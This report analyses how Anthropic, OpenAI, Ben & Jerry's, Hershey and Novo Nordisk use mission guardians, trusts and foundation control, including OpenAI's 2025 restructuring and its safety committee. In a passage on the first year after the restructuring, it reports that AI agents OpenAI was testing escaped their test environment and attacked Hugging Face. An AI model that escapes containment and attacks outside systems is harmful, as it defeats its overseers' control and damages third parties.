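Anthropic justifies Class F by saying that its seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." Its registration statement defends the trust by saying that limiting the trustees' exposure to the company's financial results makes them independent enough to check that the company is striking the right balance. The two arguments are compatible if the groups have different weaknesses: the founders have fortunes and reputations at stake, while the trustees have no stock but know less about the models than the founders do.

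The founders' votes protect Anthropic's mission from unwanted buyers and activist investors. Gadinis gave the example of Twitter, whose directors could not have refused Elon Musk's very high offer in 2022 merely because they distrusted him. Directors of a public benefit corporation could weigh the effect on the public before selling. At Anthropic, a buyer would also have to persuade the founders, since a merger would need their votes. An activist investor who wanted faster releases would have to persuade them too.

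Neither protection helps if the founders themselves take too much risk. Mowshowitz expects them to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely, with the trust taking over only after enough of them have left. This fits the voting rules, because once Class F ended, ordinary stockholders would elect three directors and the founders could no longer use their votes to keep control of the nominating committee. The trust would then probably be freer than it is now to choose all four of its directors.

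Lichtenberg notes that large investors have opposed unequal voting rights for years, usually because founders may neglect investors' returns. Anthropic's structure gives them another reason to object, since the trust must consider people who own no stock, but they bought the shares anyway. *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), a podcast discussion with the law professor Roberto Tallarita, treats the arrangement as an experiment in corporate governance. Anthropic also called it an experiment in 2023, when explaining why stockholders should be able to undo the trust, but it has since made that much harder for outside stockholders to do.

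Gadinis thinks investors may do as much to hold Anthropic to account, by questioning it as they would any public company, as its special structure does. Investors can at least find out when the trust leaves a board seat empty, as it did for months before the listing.

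## OpenAI as a public benefit corporation controlled by a foundation

Unlike Anthropic's trustees, who can choose directors but cannot stop a release, OpenAI's nonprofit formally has both powers. On October 28, 2025, OpenAI turned its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, whose investors own ordinary stock with no limit on their returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, had been due to lose all control of the business, but it kept a narrower form of control after two state attorneys general intervened.

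### Why OpenAI gave up the caps

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. The investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not change its structure within two years. In March 2025 SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, led a $40 billion round that could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year. These investors had no vote on the nonprofit's board, but they could attach conditions to money that OpenAI needed.

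*The State of Social Enterprise and the Law* (2026), a report from the Grunin Center at New York University's law school, explains that the caps risked putting off investors who wanted very large gains. OpenAI gave a similar reason in December 2024, when it said that large investors wanted conventional equity. Sam Altman gave staff another reason in May 2025, saying the caps had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate artificial general intelligence (AGI), but not when many companies were building it.

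Altman's reason is only partly convincing. The caps were meant to share an enormous windfall with the public, and a company could still earn such a windfall even if several succeeded. But a company with caps will find it harder to raise money if its rivals offer unlimited returns. OpenAI raised money easily after it removed the caps, taking in $122 billion in March 2026.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

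OpenAI's first plan, announced in December 2024, went much further than removing the caps. A new PBC would run the business, and the nonprofit would become a separate charity working in fields such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have had no more say over AI models than any other minority stockholder. News reports put its proposed stake at about $30 billion. The *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, calculates that this was 9 to 19 percent of the company, depending on the valuation.

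The group had set out its legal objection in *An Open Letter* that April. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation commits the nonprofit to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The group argued that control over how AGI is developed was so important to this purpose that giving it up would breach the directors' duty to the public and exceed the nonprofit's legal powers. Former OpenAI employees made related arguments in a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit, according to The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*.

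The critics could not stop the plan themselves, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California could try. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means everyone. Kathy Jennings, who holds that office, opened a review in October 2024 and hired her own lawyers and financial advisers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, ran a parallel investigation because OpenAI has its headquarters and charitable assets in his state.

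On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive. In February, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights to defend against a takeover bid from Musk, as Not For Private Gain notes.

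The reversal did not satisfy the critics. In a second letter that May, Not For Private Gain objected that directors of a PBC, unlike directors under the old structure, would not have to put the charitable mission above everything else. In a letter to Bonta responding to another petition from opponents, OpenAI (2025) said it would continue to comply fully with the law and that many of the opponents' arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts."

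### Stakes and votes after October 2025

The restructuring gave everyone the same kind of stock, as OpenAI's *Our structure* explains, but only the Foundation can appoint directors.

| Holder | Stake in October 2025 | Power over the PBC's directors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26%, plus a right to more shares | Appoints all of them and can remove any |
| Microsoft | About 27% | Votes with other stockholders on removal |
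| Employees and other investors | 47% | Vote with other stockholders on removal |

The Foundation's power comes from its Class N stock, which is separate from its 26 percent stake. It could therefore sell that entire stake and still control the board, as Bracy and Aguilar (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*.

According to Not For Private Gain, the PBC's charter also lets stockholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though stockholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. OpenAI's description leaves out this power. In October 2025, the other stockholders would have needed about 90 percent of their combined votes to remove a director if the Foundation was opposed. Even then, the Foundation would choose the replacement, so investors could put pressure on a cautious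 board but could not appoint their own directors.

Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion. The company also received rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any developed after AGI, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud computing. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. The new terms required an independent panel to confirm any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, but the companies dropped the AGI clause in April 2026. Now that Microsoft's license covers AGI, the nonprofit has no special right to govern AGI beyond its powers over directors and safety.

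### What the Foundation gained and gave up

Under the capped structure, the nonprofit was due everything left after $275 billion in capped claims had been paid, based on the 2023 agreement. With a fixed stake, it receives 26 percent of every dollar distributed. The table compares what the nonprofit would receive under each structure for different sums that OpenAI might distribute. The third column assumes five of the 20 percent yearly cap increases that OpenAI had agreed to. The figures exclude the nonprofit's own small capped claim, its right to further shares, and later investors.

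| Total distributed | Nonprofit's share under the 2023 caps | After five increases in the caps | With a fixed 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $52 billion |
| $500 billion | $225 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $725 billion | $316 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $4.3 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

With the caps at their 2023 level, the Foundation would receive the same amount under both arrangements if OpenAI distributed about $372 billion, because 26 percent of that sum and the amount left after subtracting $275 billion are both about $97 billion. After five increases in the caps, the break-even point rises to about $925 billion. The fixed stake is better for the Foundation if OpenAI does moderately well, but much worse if OpenAI becomes as rich as its founders thought AGI might make it.

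The table makes the caps look somewhat better than they were, because each new investor would have added another capped claim. For example, if the investors in the 2024 and 2025 rounds had accepted caps of ten times their $46.6 billion, they would have been due $466 billion before the nonprofit received its remainder. A fixed stake is also easier to value and sell, so the Foundation can start giving money away without waiting for investors to reach their caps.

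OpenAI gave the Foundation a warrant, a right to receive more shares later, to make up for some of the lost windfall. It pays out if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The Foundation gets more shares the higher the price is, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the Foundation's rights to shares were worth $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, in addition to $140.2 billion of equity. The $26.8 billion is the present value of rights that pay out only if OpenAI does extremely well, so it can't be compared directly with the trillions in the last row.

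Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed and could bias the people who decide whether a model is safe. The effect on any one decision is probably small, because a delay of a few months in 2026 would hardly affect the share price in 2040. The effect might be larger if directors believed that a delay would make OpenAI permanently lose its lead.

New investment also dilutes the Foundation's stake. If all of the $122 billion raised in March 2026 went into new shares, the stake fell from 26 to about 22 percent, worth $190 billion at the new valuation of $852 billion. The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025 and planned to spend at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026. That $1 billion is only about half a percent of its wealth, but nearly all of that wealth is stock in OpenAI, which was not publicly traded.

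### What the attorneys general obtained

Bonta and Jennings let the restructuring go ahead on about 20 conditions each. Bonta's are in California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which he signed with the nonprofit, and Jennings set out hers in a statement that she did not object. The two sets largely match. These are the main conditions:

| Condition | Main legal basis | Who can enforce it |
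|---|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints and can remove the PBC's directors | The PBC's charter | The Foundation; the attorneys general |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | The PBC's charter | Stockholders, including the Foundation; the attorneys general |
| A Foundation committee can halt a release | A contract between the Foundation and the PBC | The Foundation; the attorneys general |
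| At least two Foundation directors stay off the PBC's board | The conditions themselves | The attorneys general |
| The attorneys general get notice of major changes | The conditions themselves | The attorneys general |

Members of the public can't enforce any of them. The Foundation is also unlikely to sue, since most of its directors run the company it would be suing. The attorneys general are therefore the most important enforcers. They can rely on the conditions or on their general power to supervise charities. Under California's agreement, disputes go to a court in San Francisco, and the agreement can end only if both sides consent in writing.

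#### Control of the board

While the Foundation holds its Class N stock, the PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, merge, sell major assets or issue more Class N stock. The PBC also needs approval, with a limited exception for acquisitions, to let other stockholders vote for directors. Investors therefore cannot take control by outvoting the Foundation. But the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N stock, and the conditions don't give either attorney general a veto over that decision.

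#### The rule on safety decisions

Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) usually balance stockholders' interests against other interests, but OpenAI's charter says its directors may consider only the mission on "safety and security issues." If delaying a model's release would cost $2 billion in sales, an ordinary PBC board could weigh that loss against the risk of releasing the model, but OpenAI's board may not count it as a loss to stockholders.

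This is a much stronger commitment to safety than Delaware's statute requires, but it has two gaps. The directors could argue that sales serve the mission by paying for research that keeps OpenAI ahead of less careful rivals. They could also decide that a question is not about safety, because neither the charter nor the conditions fully define the term, although the rule explicitly covers decisions by the Foundation's safety committee. Not For Private Gain says the rule should also explicitly cover subjects such as lobbying, where commercial interests may also conflict with the mission.

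#### The Safety and Security Committee

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models, and can require the company to reduce risks or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's safety and security actions. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the committee can act on a single model without first replacing directors.

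The chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the PBC's board, but he can attend its meetings and see the information its directors receive. This restriction applies only to the chair. When OpenAI made Kolter chair in 2024, the other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, all of whom later joined the PBC's board. OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority.

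The PBC has to supply the Foundation with the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation would therefore be partly responsible if the committee were short of staff.

#### Separate directors and notice

Within a year, at least one director besides Kolter had to serve only on the Foundation's board. Directors who sit on both boards must attend yearly training, provided by the PBC's own compliance officer and outside lawyers, on their duties to each board.

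The Foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights. California's attorney general must also receive notice before either headquarters leaves the state. Bonta can hire experts to study the change at the Foundation's expense. Neither he nor Jennings can block a change by refusing permission, but the notice period gives them time to ask a court to intervene.

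The PBC must also publish an annual report on its mission, which Delaware law does not require. The Grunin Center criticizes this condition for not specifying what OpenAI has to measure. It also doubts that smaller companies would receive the same scrutiny, since attorneys general have limited staff.

### The first year

Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed 20 of the conditions in September 2026. It rated five as met and presumed that OpenAI was complying with another eight, largely because nothing public suggested otherwise. It found three possible breaches, involving the safety rule, the Foundation's resources and the independence of directors. It considered the rest partly met, uncertain or, as with the first annual report, not yet due.

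Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit is the best evidence that the safety committee uses its power. He said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no resistance. He did not identify the models in that account, so outsiders can't tell how serious the delays were. Some of the delays may have happened before the restructuring, because the committee already existed then.

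The nonprofit dismissed the chief executive in 2023, though it could not make the decision last, and according to Kolter's testimony it had delayed releases without a crisis. Both actions count against the criticism made by Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business.

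The possible breach of the safety rule concerns an attack that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation. Not For Private Gain says it is unknown whether the committee had heard about earlier containment failures. The rule forbids directors from putting stockholders' money first. The attack shows that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate, but it does not show that directors broke this rule.

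California Attorney General Bonta sued over the attack in November 2026 (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the Foundation and the PBC and alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without proper oversight. The suit relies on state unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which Bonta could also have used against an ordinary share company.

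#### Eleven directors, nine of them on both boards

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former Anthropic trustee, joined the Foundation's board on September 9, 2026, seven weeks before the deadline for a second separate director. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring, credits OpenAI with meeting "the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent."

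That assessment is fair, and OpenAI may not have met even the minimum. Delaware asked for two directors who did not serve on the PBC's board, and it now has them. But California's agreement refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) besides Kolter, and OpenAI had told the public that a second director would "transition" to serving only the Foundation. On a strict reading, an existing director should have left the PBC's board. OpenAI instead added a new person, so nobody had to give up a seat. Bonta has not publicly objected.

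The Foundation now has 11 directors, and nine also sit on the PBC's board. The other two, Christiano and Kolter, would need four of those nine to win a vote on replacing the PBC's directors. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance" and keeps the mission and commercial success moving together. It may also help directors learn what is happening inside the company, which OpenAI's directors struggled to do in 2023, but it means the Foundation's directors are mostly supervising themselves.

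Several directors also have business interests connected with OpenAI. The table is based on Not For Private Gain and *OpenAI Report Card*.

| Director | Outside interest |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that deal with OpenAI, including the fusion company Helion Energy |
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models |
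| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora, an OpenAI customer; owns stock in the chipmaker Cerebras |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers |
| David Vélez and Robin Vince | Run the banks Nubank and BNY, both OpenAI customers |

Some of these interests are more worrying than others. A bank that buys OpenAI's software has little to gain from an unsafe release and might prefer a more reliable product. The Cerebras shares are a clearer conflict, because OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after the restructuring. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also owned Cerebras shares. Ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, to examine Altman's dealings.

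A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent, but the board decides who qualifies. OpenAI describes every Foundation director it listed after the restructuring, except Altman, as independent. That is true in the narrow sense that none of the others is an employee.

#### Staff and the wording of the mission

By September 2026 the Foundation had no chief executive and no publicly identified staff to help it oversee the PBC. Taylor testified that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization." He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe all the nonprofit's duties. Still, a few part-time directors would struggle to check the work of a company with thousands of employees.

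*OpenAI Report Card* also criticizes OpenAI for removing safety from its mission, and Gioino (2026) reports that it did so when it restructured. The change is narrower than this suggests. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) traces it to the nonprofit's tax filing for 2024, which no longer mentioned building AI that "safely benefits humanity." The attorneys general required the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation to stay the same, and Not For Private Gain considers that condition met. A tax filing does not determine directors' duties, but OpenAI had no obvious reason to delete "safely" if it wanted to emphasize safety.

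### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk had asked a court to undo the restructuring. He gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, left its board in 2018, and sued in federal court in August 2024. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 to block the restructuring before trial. By the time the case reached a jury in 2026, Musk's main claims were that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust created by his donations and had unjustly enriched themselves. He accused Microsoft of helping them.

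In April 2026 Musk changed his demands. According to Grunin Center, they included removing Altman from the nonprofit's board, dismissing Altman and Brockman from the company, and reversing the creation of the PBC. Any money recovered would go to the nonprofit, and Michigan Public (2026) put the possible sum at up to $150 billion. OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk's donations had come with no conditions, so there was no trust to enforce.

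On May 18, after deliberating for less than two hours, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, so they did not decide who was right about the trust. They cleared Microsoft on the same ground. Musk had three years to sue from when he knew, or should have known, about the alleged breach, which made August 2021 the cutoff. According to Daily Journal, OpenAI argued that he had stopped donating directly in 2017 and that it had created the for-profit arm in 2019, while Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the profit caps. The 2023 agreement in fact kept caps and provided for them to rise.

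The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal, according to Al Jazeera's *Elon Musk loses US lawsuit against OpenAI*. The judge warned that an appeal would be difficult, because when Musk knew enough to sue was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer.

The restructuring therefore remains in place, but no court has ruled that it was consistent with OpenAI's charitable purpose. The attorneys general were not parties to the case, and the verdict has no bearing on whether OpenAI has kept its promises to them.

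### The postponed stock market listing

OpenAI announced on June 8, 2026 that it had confidentially filed for a listing but had not decided when to go ahead (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In August its finance chief told employees that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027 or sooner, but it shelved the plan in September.

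As at Anthropic, a listing would make it much easier for stockholders to sue over the balancing duty. At a valuation of $852 billion, the stake they need would fall from about $17 billion to $2 million. Investors and the public would also see more of the documents that govern the Foundation's powers. Bracy belongs to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 organizations that asked the SEC to require OpenAI to fully disclose its governance before any listing.

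New investors might demand weaker controls, as investors did in 2024. The Foundation would have to approve any loss of its Class N powers, but nine of the 11 people making that decision would also be directors of the company raising the money.

### Is a PBC the wrong form for a nonprofit's business?

Delaware created the PBC for businesses that wanted to add a public purpose to the pursuit of profit. In *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, Goldblatt argues that OpenAI instead used it to add the pursuit of profit to an organization that already had a public purpose. He identifies three parts of the law that work badly when it is used this way.

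First, the statute's protection for balancing decisions lets directors of an ordinary company give up some profit for the public's sake, but at OpenAI, where the mission used to come first, it lets them give up some of the mission for profit. Second, the usual charter clause excusing carelessness covers the decisions that Goldblatt thinks most need policing in a mission-controlled company. Third, a court has no standard for judging the balance, because the benefit of humanity is too vague to measure and profit is now a legitimate aim.

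His first point is strongest for decisions that OpenAI does not classify as safety or security, such as what products to build or how to lobby. On safety, the charter forbids the balancing that worries him, provided directors apply the rule honestly. His second point matters less while the main enforcers are attorneys general, who can ask a court for orders as well as money. His third point is hard to answer, because even directors who consider only the mission, as the safety rule requires, can disagree completely about whether releasing a model would benefit humanity.

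Fried and Reiter, with nearly the opposite concern, argue that the restructuring did little to protect investors from another crisis like that of 2023, because the Foundation still chooses the directors, can veto major transactions and can block actions on safety grounds. Both arguments can be right, since the outcome depends on who sits on the Foundation's board. A determined board could still do great damage to investors' interests, while one that mostly agrees with management could legally let profit take priority on many questions.

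Goldblatt also doubts that stricter rules for PBCs would solve the problem. Commercial pressure can change a company gradually without producing a decision that a committee has to review, an executive can act without asking the board, and a government can make demands that no company can refuse. He thinks a structure like OpenAI's is still useful because it can make failures visible and costly, which gives regulators a reason to act. But this depends on OpenAI publishing enough for outsiders to notice failures, and it has not disclosed the safety committee's contract, the size of the warrant or the details of the two delayed releases.

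## Mission guardians outside AI: Ben & Jerry's, Hershey and Novo Nordisk

OpenAI and Anthropic have combined mission guardians with outside investors for less than a decade. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's began doing so in 2000. Fried and Reiter know of no other company whose guardians' aims conflicted so sharply with investors' interests. The chocolate maker Hershey and the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk also have controllers whom ordinary investors did not choose, but those controllers mostly want the company to make money.

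### What Unilever agreed to in 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and kept control through multi-class stock after it went public. By 1999 its share price had fallen nearly 50 percent from its peak. The consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000 and agreed, to get the deal, to share power with a board it could not choose.

Unilever filled two of that board's 11 seats, one of them with the subsidiary's chief executive. Independent directors held the other nine. They elected their own successors, and Unilever could not remove them. The first independent directors had been directors before the sale.

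Under the agreement, Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, and it directed charitable giving. It could also stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in a way that a majority of directors reasonably thought would damage the brand's integrity. But the employees worked for the chief executive, so the directors could carry out very little themselves.

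For two decades, Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's directors kept their disputes private. The directors say that in 2008 they objected to closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and that Unilever gave way. If so, they protected jobs in the town. They also more than once considered suing Unilever.

### The decision on Israel

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's under license since the late 1980s, including in Israeli settlements in the West Bank. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, the board decided to end sales in the settlements. Ben & Jerry's announced it would not renew Zinger's license when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive had a sentence added to the announcement saying the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement," but the board told NBC that this was not its position. According to Fried and Reiter, Israeli law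 prevented a company from refusing to sell in the settlements while selling elsewhere in the country, so the board could end the settlement sales only by leaving Israel altogether.

At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Zinger and some of Unilever's investors sued Unilever in the United States, and Ben & Jerry's faced two class actions in Israel. Fried and Reiter estimate that Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion within a short period, while Gioino gives $20 to $26 billion over the following months. Both figures are far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. The boycott can't explain all of the fall, because Unilever also published disappointing results that July. Fried and Reiter also mention the departure of Unilever's chief executive, who had by then led a failed bid for part of the drug company GSK.

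The directors had tried to end Zinger's license, but Unilever settled with him in June 2022 by giving him the rights to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the West Bank under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The settlement made him the owner of the business.

### How the directors lost their seats

The board sued Unilever the next month and won a settlement that December. Unilever promised $5 million for human rights groups and later agreed to spend $2 million a year on Palestinian almonds or the farmers who grow them. Anuradha Mittal, who chaired the board, could choose the groups with Unilever's consent. In March 2024 an arbitrator ruled that Unilever had reasonably rejected her first choices. The board sued again that November, accusing Unilever of blocking donations and censoring statements about Gaza, which Unilever denied.

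In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. It also required directors to sign its code of conduct. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign, leaving only the two company appointees on the board.

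In August 2026, a federal judge dismissed seven of the former directors' ten claims and part of an eighth. *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry’s lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* (Stempel, 2026) reports that the judge found nothing in the merger agreement that let the independent directors sue on the company's behalf, including over who sits on the board. They may still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue missed payments in their own names. The 2000 agreement gave the guardians broad responsibilities but, on this reading, little power to enforce them in court.

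Days later, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and said it intended to replace its charitable foundation. In *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026) that the company had added the directors improperly, while a spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement. The existing foundation says it will close by the end of 2026 and that Magnum cut its funding. Magnum now calls the foundation's account a "mischaracterization." In July, it had said it was "firmly committed" to funding the foundation, according to Harvey (2026) in *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*.

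Mittal has sued both companies for defamation, and they want the case dismissed. Magnum accuses her of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" conduct (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026). The founders are trying to separate the brand from Magnum (Neerman, *Long summer boosts sales at Magnum*, 2026). None of this has visibly hurt the business. Sales grew 9 percent in the first nine months of 2026, and the brand's revenue exceeds $1 billion (Brady, *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*, 2026).

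### Fried and Reiter's argument

Fried and Reiter use this history to argue that guardians can be worse than useless. They reason that a company can reward directors for a higher share price, but it has no comparable measure of benefit to humanity, so it can't pay guardians according to how well they pursue the mission. Guardians who choose their own successors, whom Fried and Reiter call "agents without principals," don't have to please investors either.

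Most critics expect mission guardians to do too little. The company needs money, its founders and business partners want growth, and its employees own stock, while the guardians gain nothing personally by resisting these pressures. Fried and Reiter accept this but think guardians' freedom also lets them do too much. If nobody can dismiss them for a reckless decision, they may harm investors and set back their own cause. Fried and Reiter call this "Ben & Jerry's risk."

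Letting investors remove the guardians, as Anthropic's failsafe originally did, reduces the risk that guardians do too much. Guardians who expect to lose their positions will avoid decisions that most investors strongly oppose. But some of those decisions may be right, so the threat of removal also makes guardians more likely to do too little. Fried and Reiter accept this drawback and still prefer an arrangement that investors can end. Since Anthropic's listing, outside investors can no longer use the failsafe on their own, so the company has moved away from the model they recommended in May 2026.

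They also doubt that guardians at one or two AI companies would help the public much, because rivals without guardians would do whatever those companies declined to do. As an example of this pressure, they cite Anthropic's announcement in February 2026 that it would no longer pause work on a dangerous model if a competitor had released a comparable one.

The claim that rivals will supply whatever one company refuses to sell is strongest for products that several companies can build. If one of five developers refuses to sell a hacking tool, its customers can go to the other four. The claim is weaker when the cautious company is ahead, because its refusal delays the product until someone catches up, and governments could use that time. It hardly applies to a company's own accidents. A developer that keeps its agents from escaping a test environment prevents harm, and its caution does not lead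 a competitor to cause the same accident. Ben & Jerry's directors did not face this problem, because they objected to the sale of their own brand in the settlements, not to ice cream in general.

### Is the evidence strong enough?

Fried and Reiter count only three companies with guardians of this kind. Investors had no way to remove the guardians at two of them, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, and both had a crisis. But even if each such company had only a one-in-three chance of a crisis, there would be a one-in-nine chance that both had one. Ben & Jerry's also went 21 years before its crisis, longer than OpenAI or Anthropic has existed. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that guardians might work well elsewhere, even indefinitely.

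Their reading of OpenAI is open to dispute, because the law firm that investigated did not attribute Sam Altman's firing to concerns about product safety. The directors clearly failed to remove him, but that does not show that they harmed their own mission.

Ben & Jerry's fits the argument better, because the result was the opposite of what the directors wanted. But the case could support the opposite lesson about power. Zinger kept selling because Unilever controlled the business and could transfer the rights over the board's objections. Directors with full control could have let his license lapse, at a high cost to Unilever. Magnum's change to the bylaws also suggests that the guardians were never as secure as Fried and Reiter's category implies. Fried and Reiter reply that no court had yet decided whether the change was legal, and that for more than four years everyone had acted as if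 Unilever could not remove the directors.

Fried and Reiter also argue that the decision fell outside the board's authority. The company's historical mission covered issues such as sustainability, philanthropy and growth hormones in milk, and its articles described that mission as "nonpartisan." The board maintained that the decision was within its responsibilities. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper, which is relevant to his judgments about who was at fault.

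### Guardians who want profits

The Hershey Trust, which supports a school, holds about 80 percent of the votes at The Hershey Company and can choose all its directors. The trustees pick their own successors, as Ben & Jerry's directors did. But they have a duty to keep the school funded, and would breach it by appointing directors who gave up profits for some other cause. Hershey is also an ordinary Delaware corporation, whose directors must put stockholders first.

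The trustees' interests still differ from investors' in some ways. In 2002 the trustees tried to sell the company, which would have given other stockholders a high price. They dropped the plan after Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to protect the local community.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation has a broader purpose. It must provide a stable basis for the company's commercial and research work, support medical research and hospital work on diabetes, and fund scientific, humanitarian and social causes. Fried and Reiter think it achieves the first aim simply by keeping control, which protects the company from takeovers. Its other aims depend on dividends, so the foundation, like other investors, benefits when the company earns more.

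The foundation can nevertheless overrule the company's board. In October 2025 Novo Nordisk's chairman and six other directors said they would leave after the foundation demanded more extensive changes to the board than they wanted. The foundation was using its power to improve the company's commercial performance. Novo Nordisk had been losing ground to a rival in weight-loss drugs, and the foundation wanted a faster response.

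| | Who chooses the guardians | What they are meant to protect | Does it conflict with profit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's (until 2025) | The guardians | A social mission and the brand | Often |
| Hershey | The guardians | Income for a school | Rarely |
| Novo Nordisk | Mostly the guardians | The company, research and charity | Rarely |
| OpenAI | The guardians | The benefit of humanity | Often |

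### What research on foundation ownership found

Novo Nordisk is one of many Danish companies owned by industrial foundations, which control a business and usually also give to charity. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (Thomsen, 2018) estimates that these companies account for 5 percent of Danish jobs but half of the country's research and development. It reviews several statistical comparisons between these companies and others.

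| Companies studied | Years | Profitability under foundations | Growth and financial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sample from Denmark's 300 largest non-financial companies | 1982–92 | Similar | Similar sales growth, steadier earnings |
| 171 companies listed in Copenhagen, 20 with foundations in control | 1996–99 | Similar, as were stock returns adjusted for risk | – |
| Danish and Swedish foundation-controlled companies, compared with listed Nordic ones | 2003–09 | Higher if listed, lower if unlisted | Slower growth, steadier earnings |
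| All foundation-owned companies in Denmark | 2000–12 | Lower overall, but higher among large companies | Slower sales growth, lower risk |

These companies also seem to last longer. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that they survived longer, borrowed less and replaced managers less often than companies with other owners. In Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* (2015), Thomsen put their lifespan at five times that of other companies.

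The foundations may not have caused all of this. Founders usually give foundations companies that have already succeeded, and such companies would probably outlive the average business under any owner. Thomsen says that causality is hard to establish because foundations rarely sell, which leaves researchers few changes of ownership to study. In *Corrigendum* (2019), Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues added that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, had helped fund the research. The funders had an obvious interest in the results, though that doesn't make the results wrong.

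The research weakens one part of Fried and Reiter's case. Thomsen reports no difference in performance between foundations whose boards choose their own members and those with members appointed by outsiders, and if anything the self-appointed boards did better. Self-appointment alone therefore doesn't seem to harm investors. The trouble at Ben & Jerry's came from combining a self-appointed board with an aim that could cost the company's owner a great deal.

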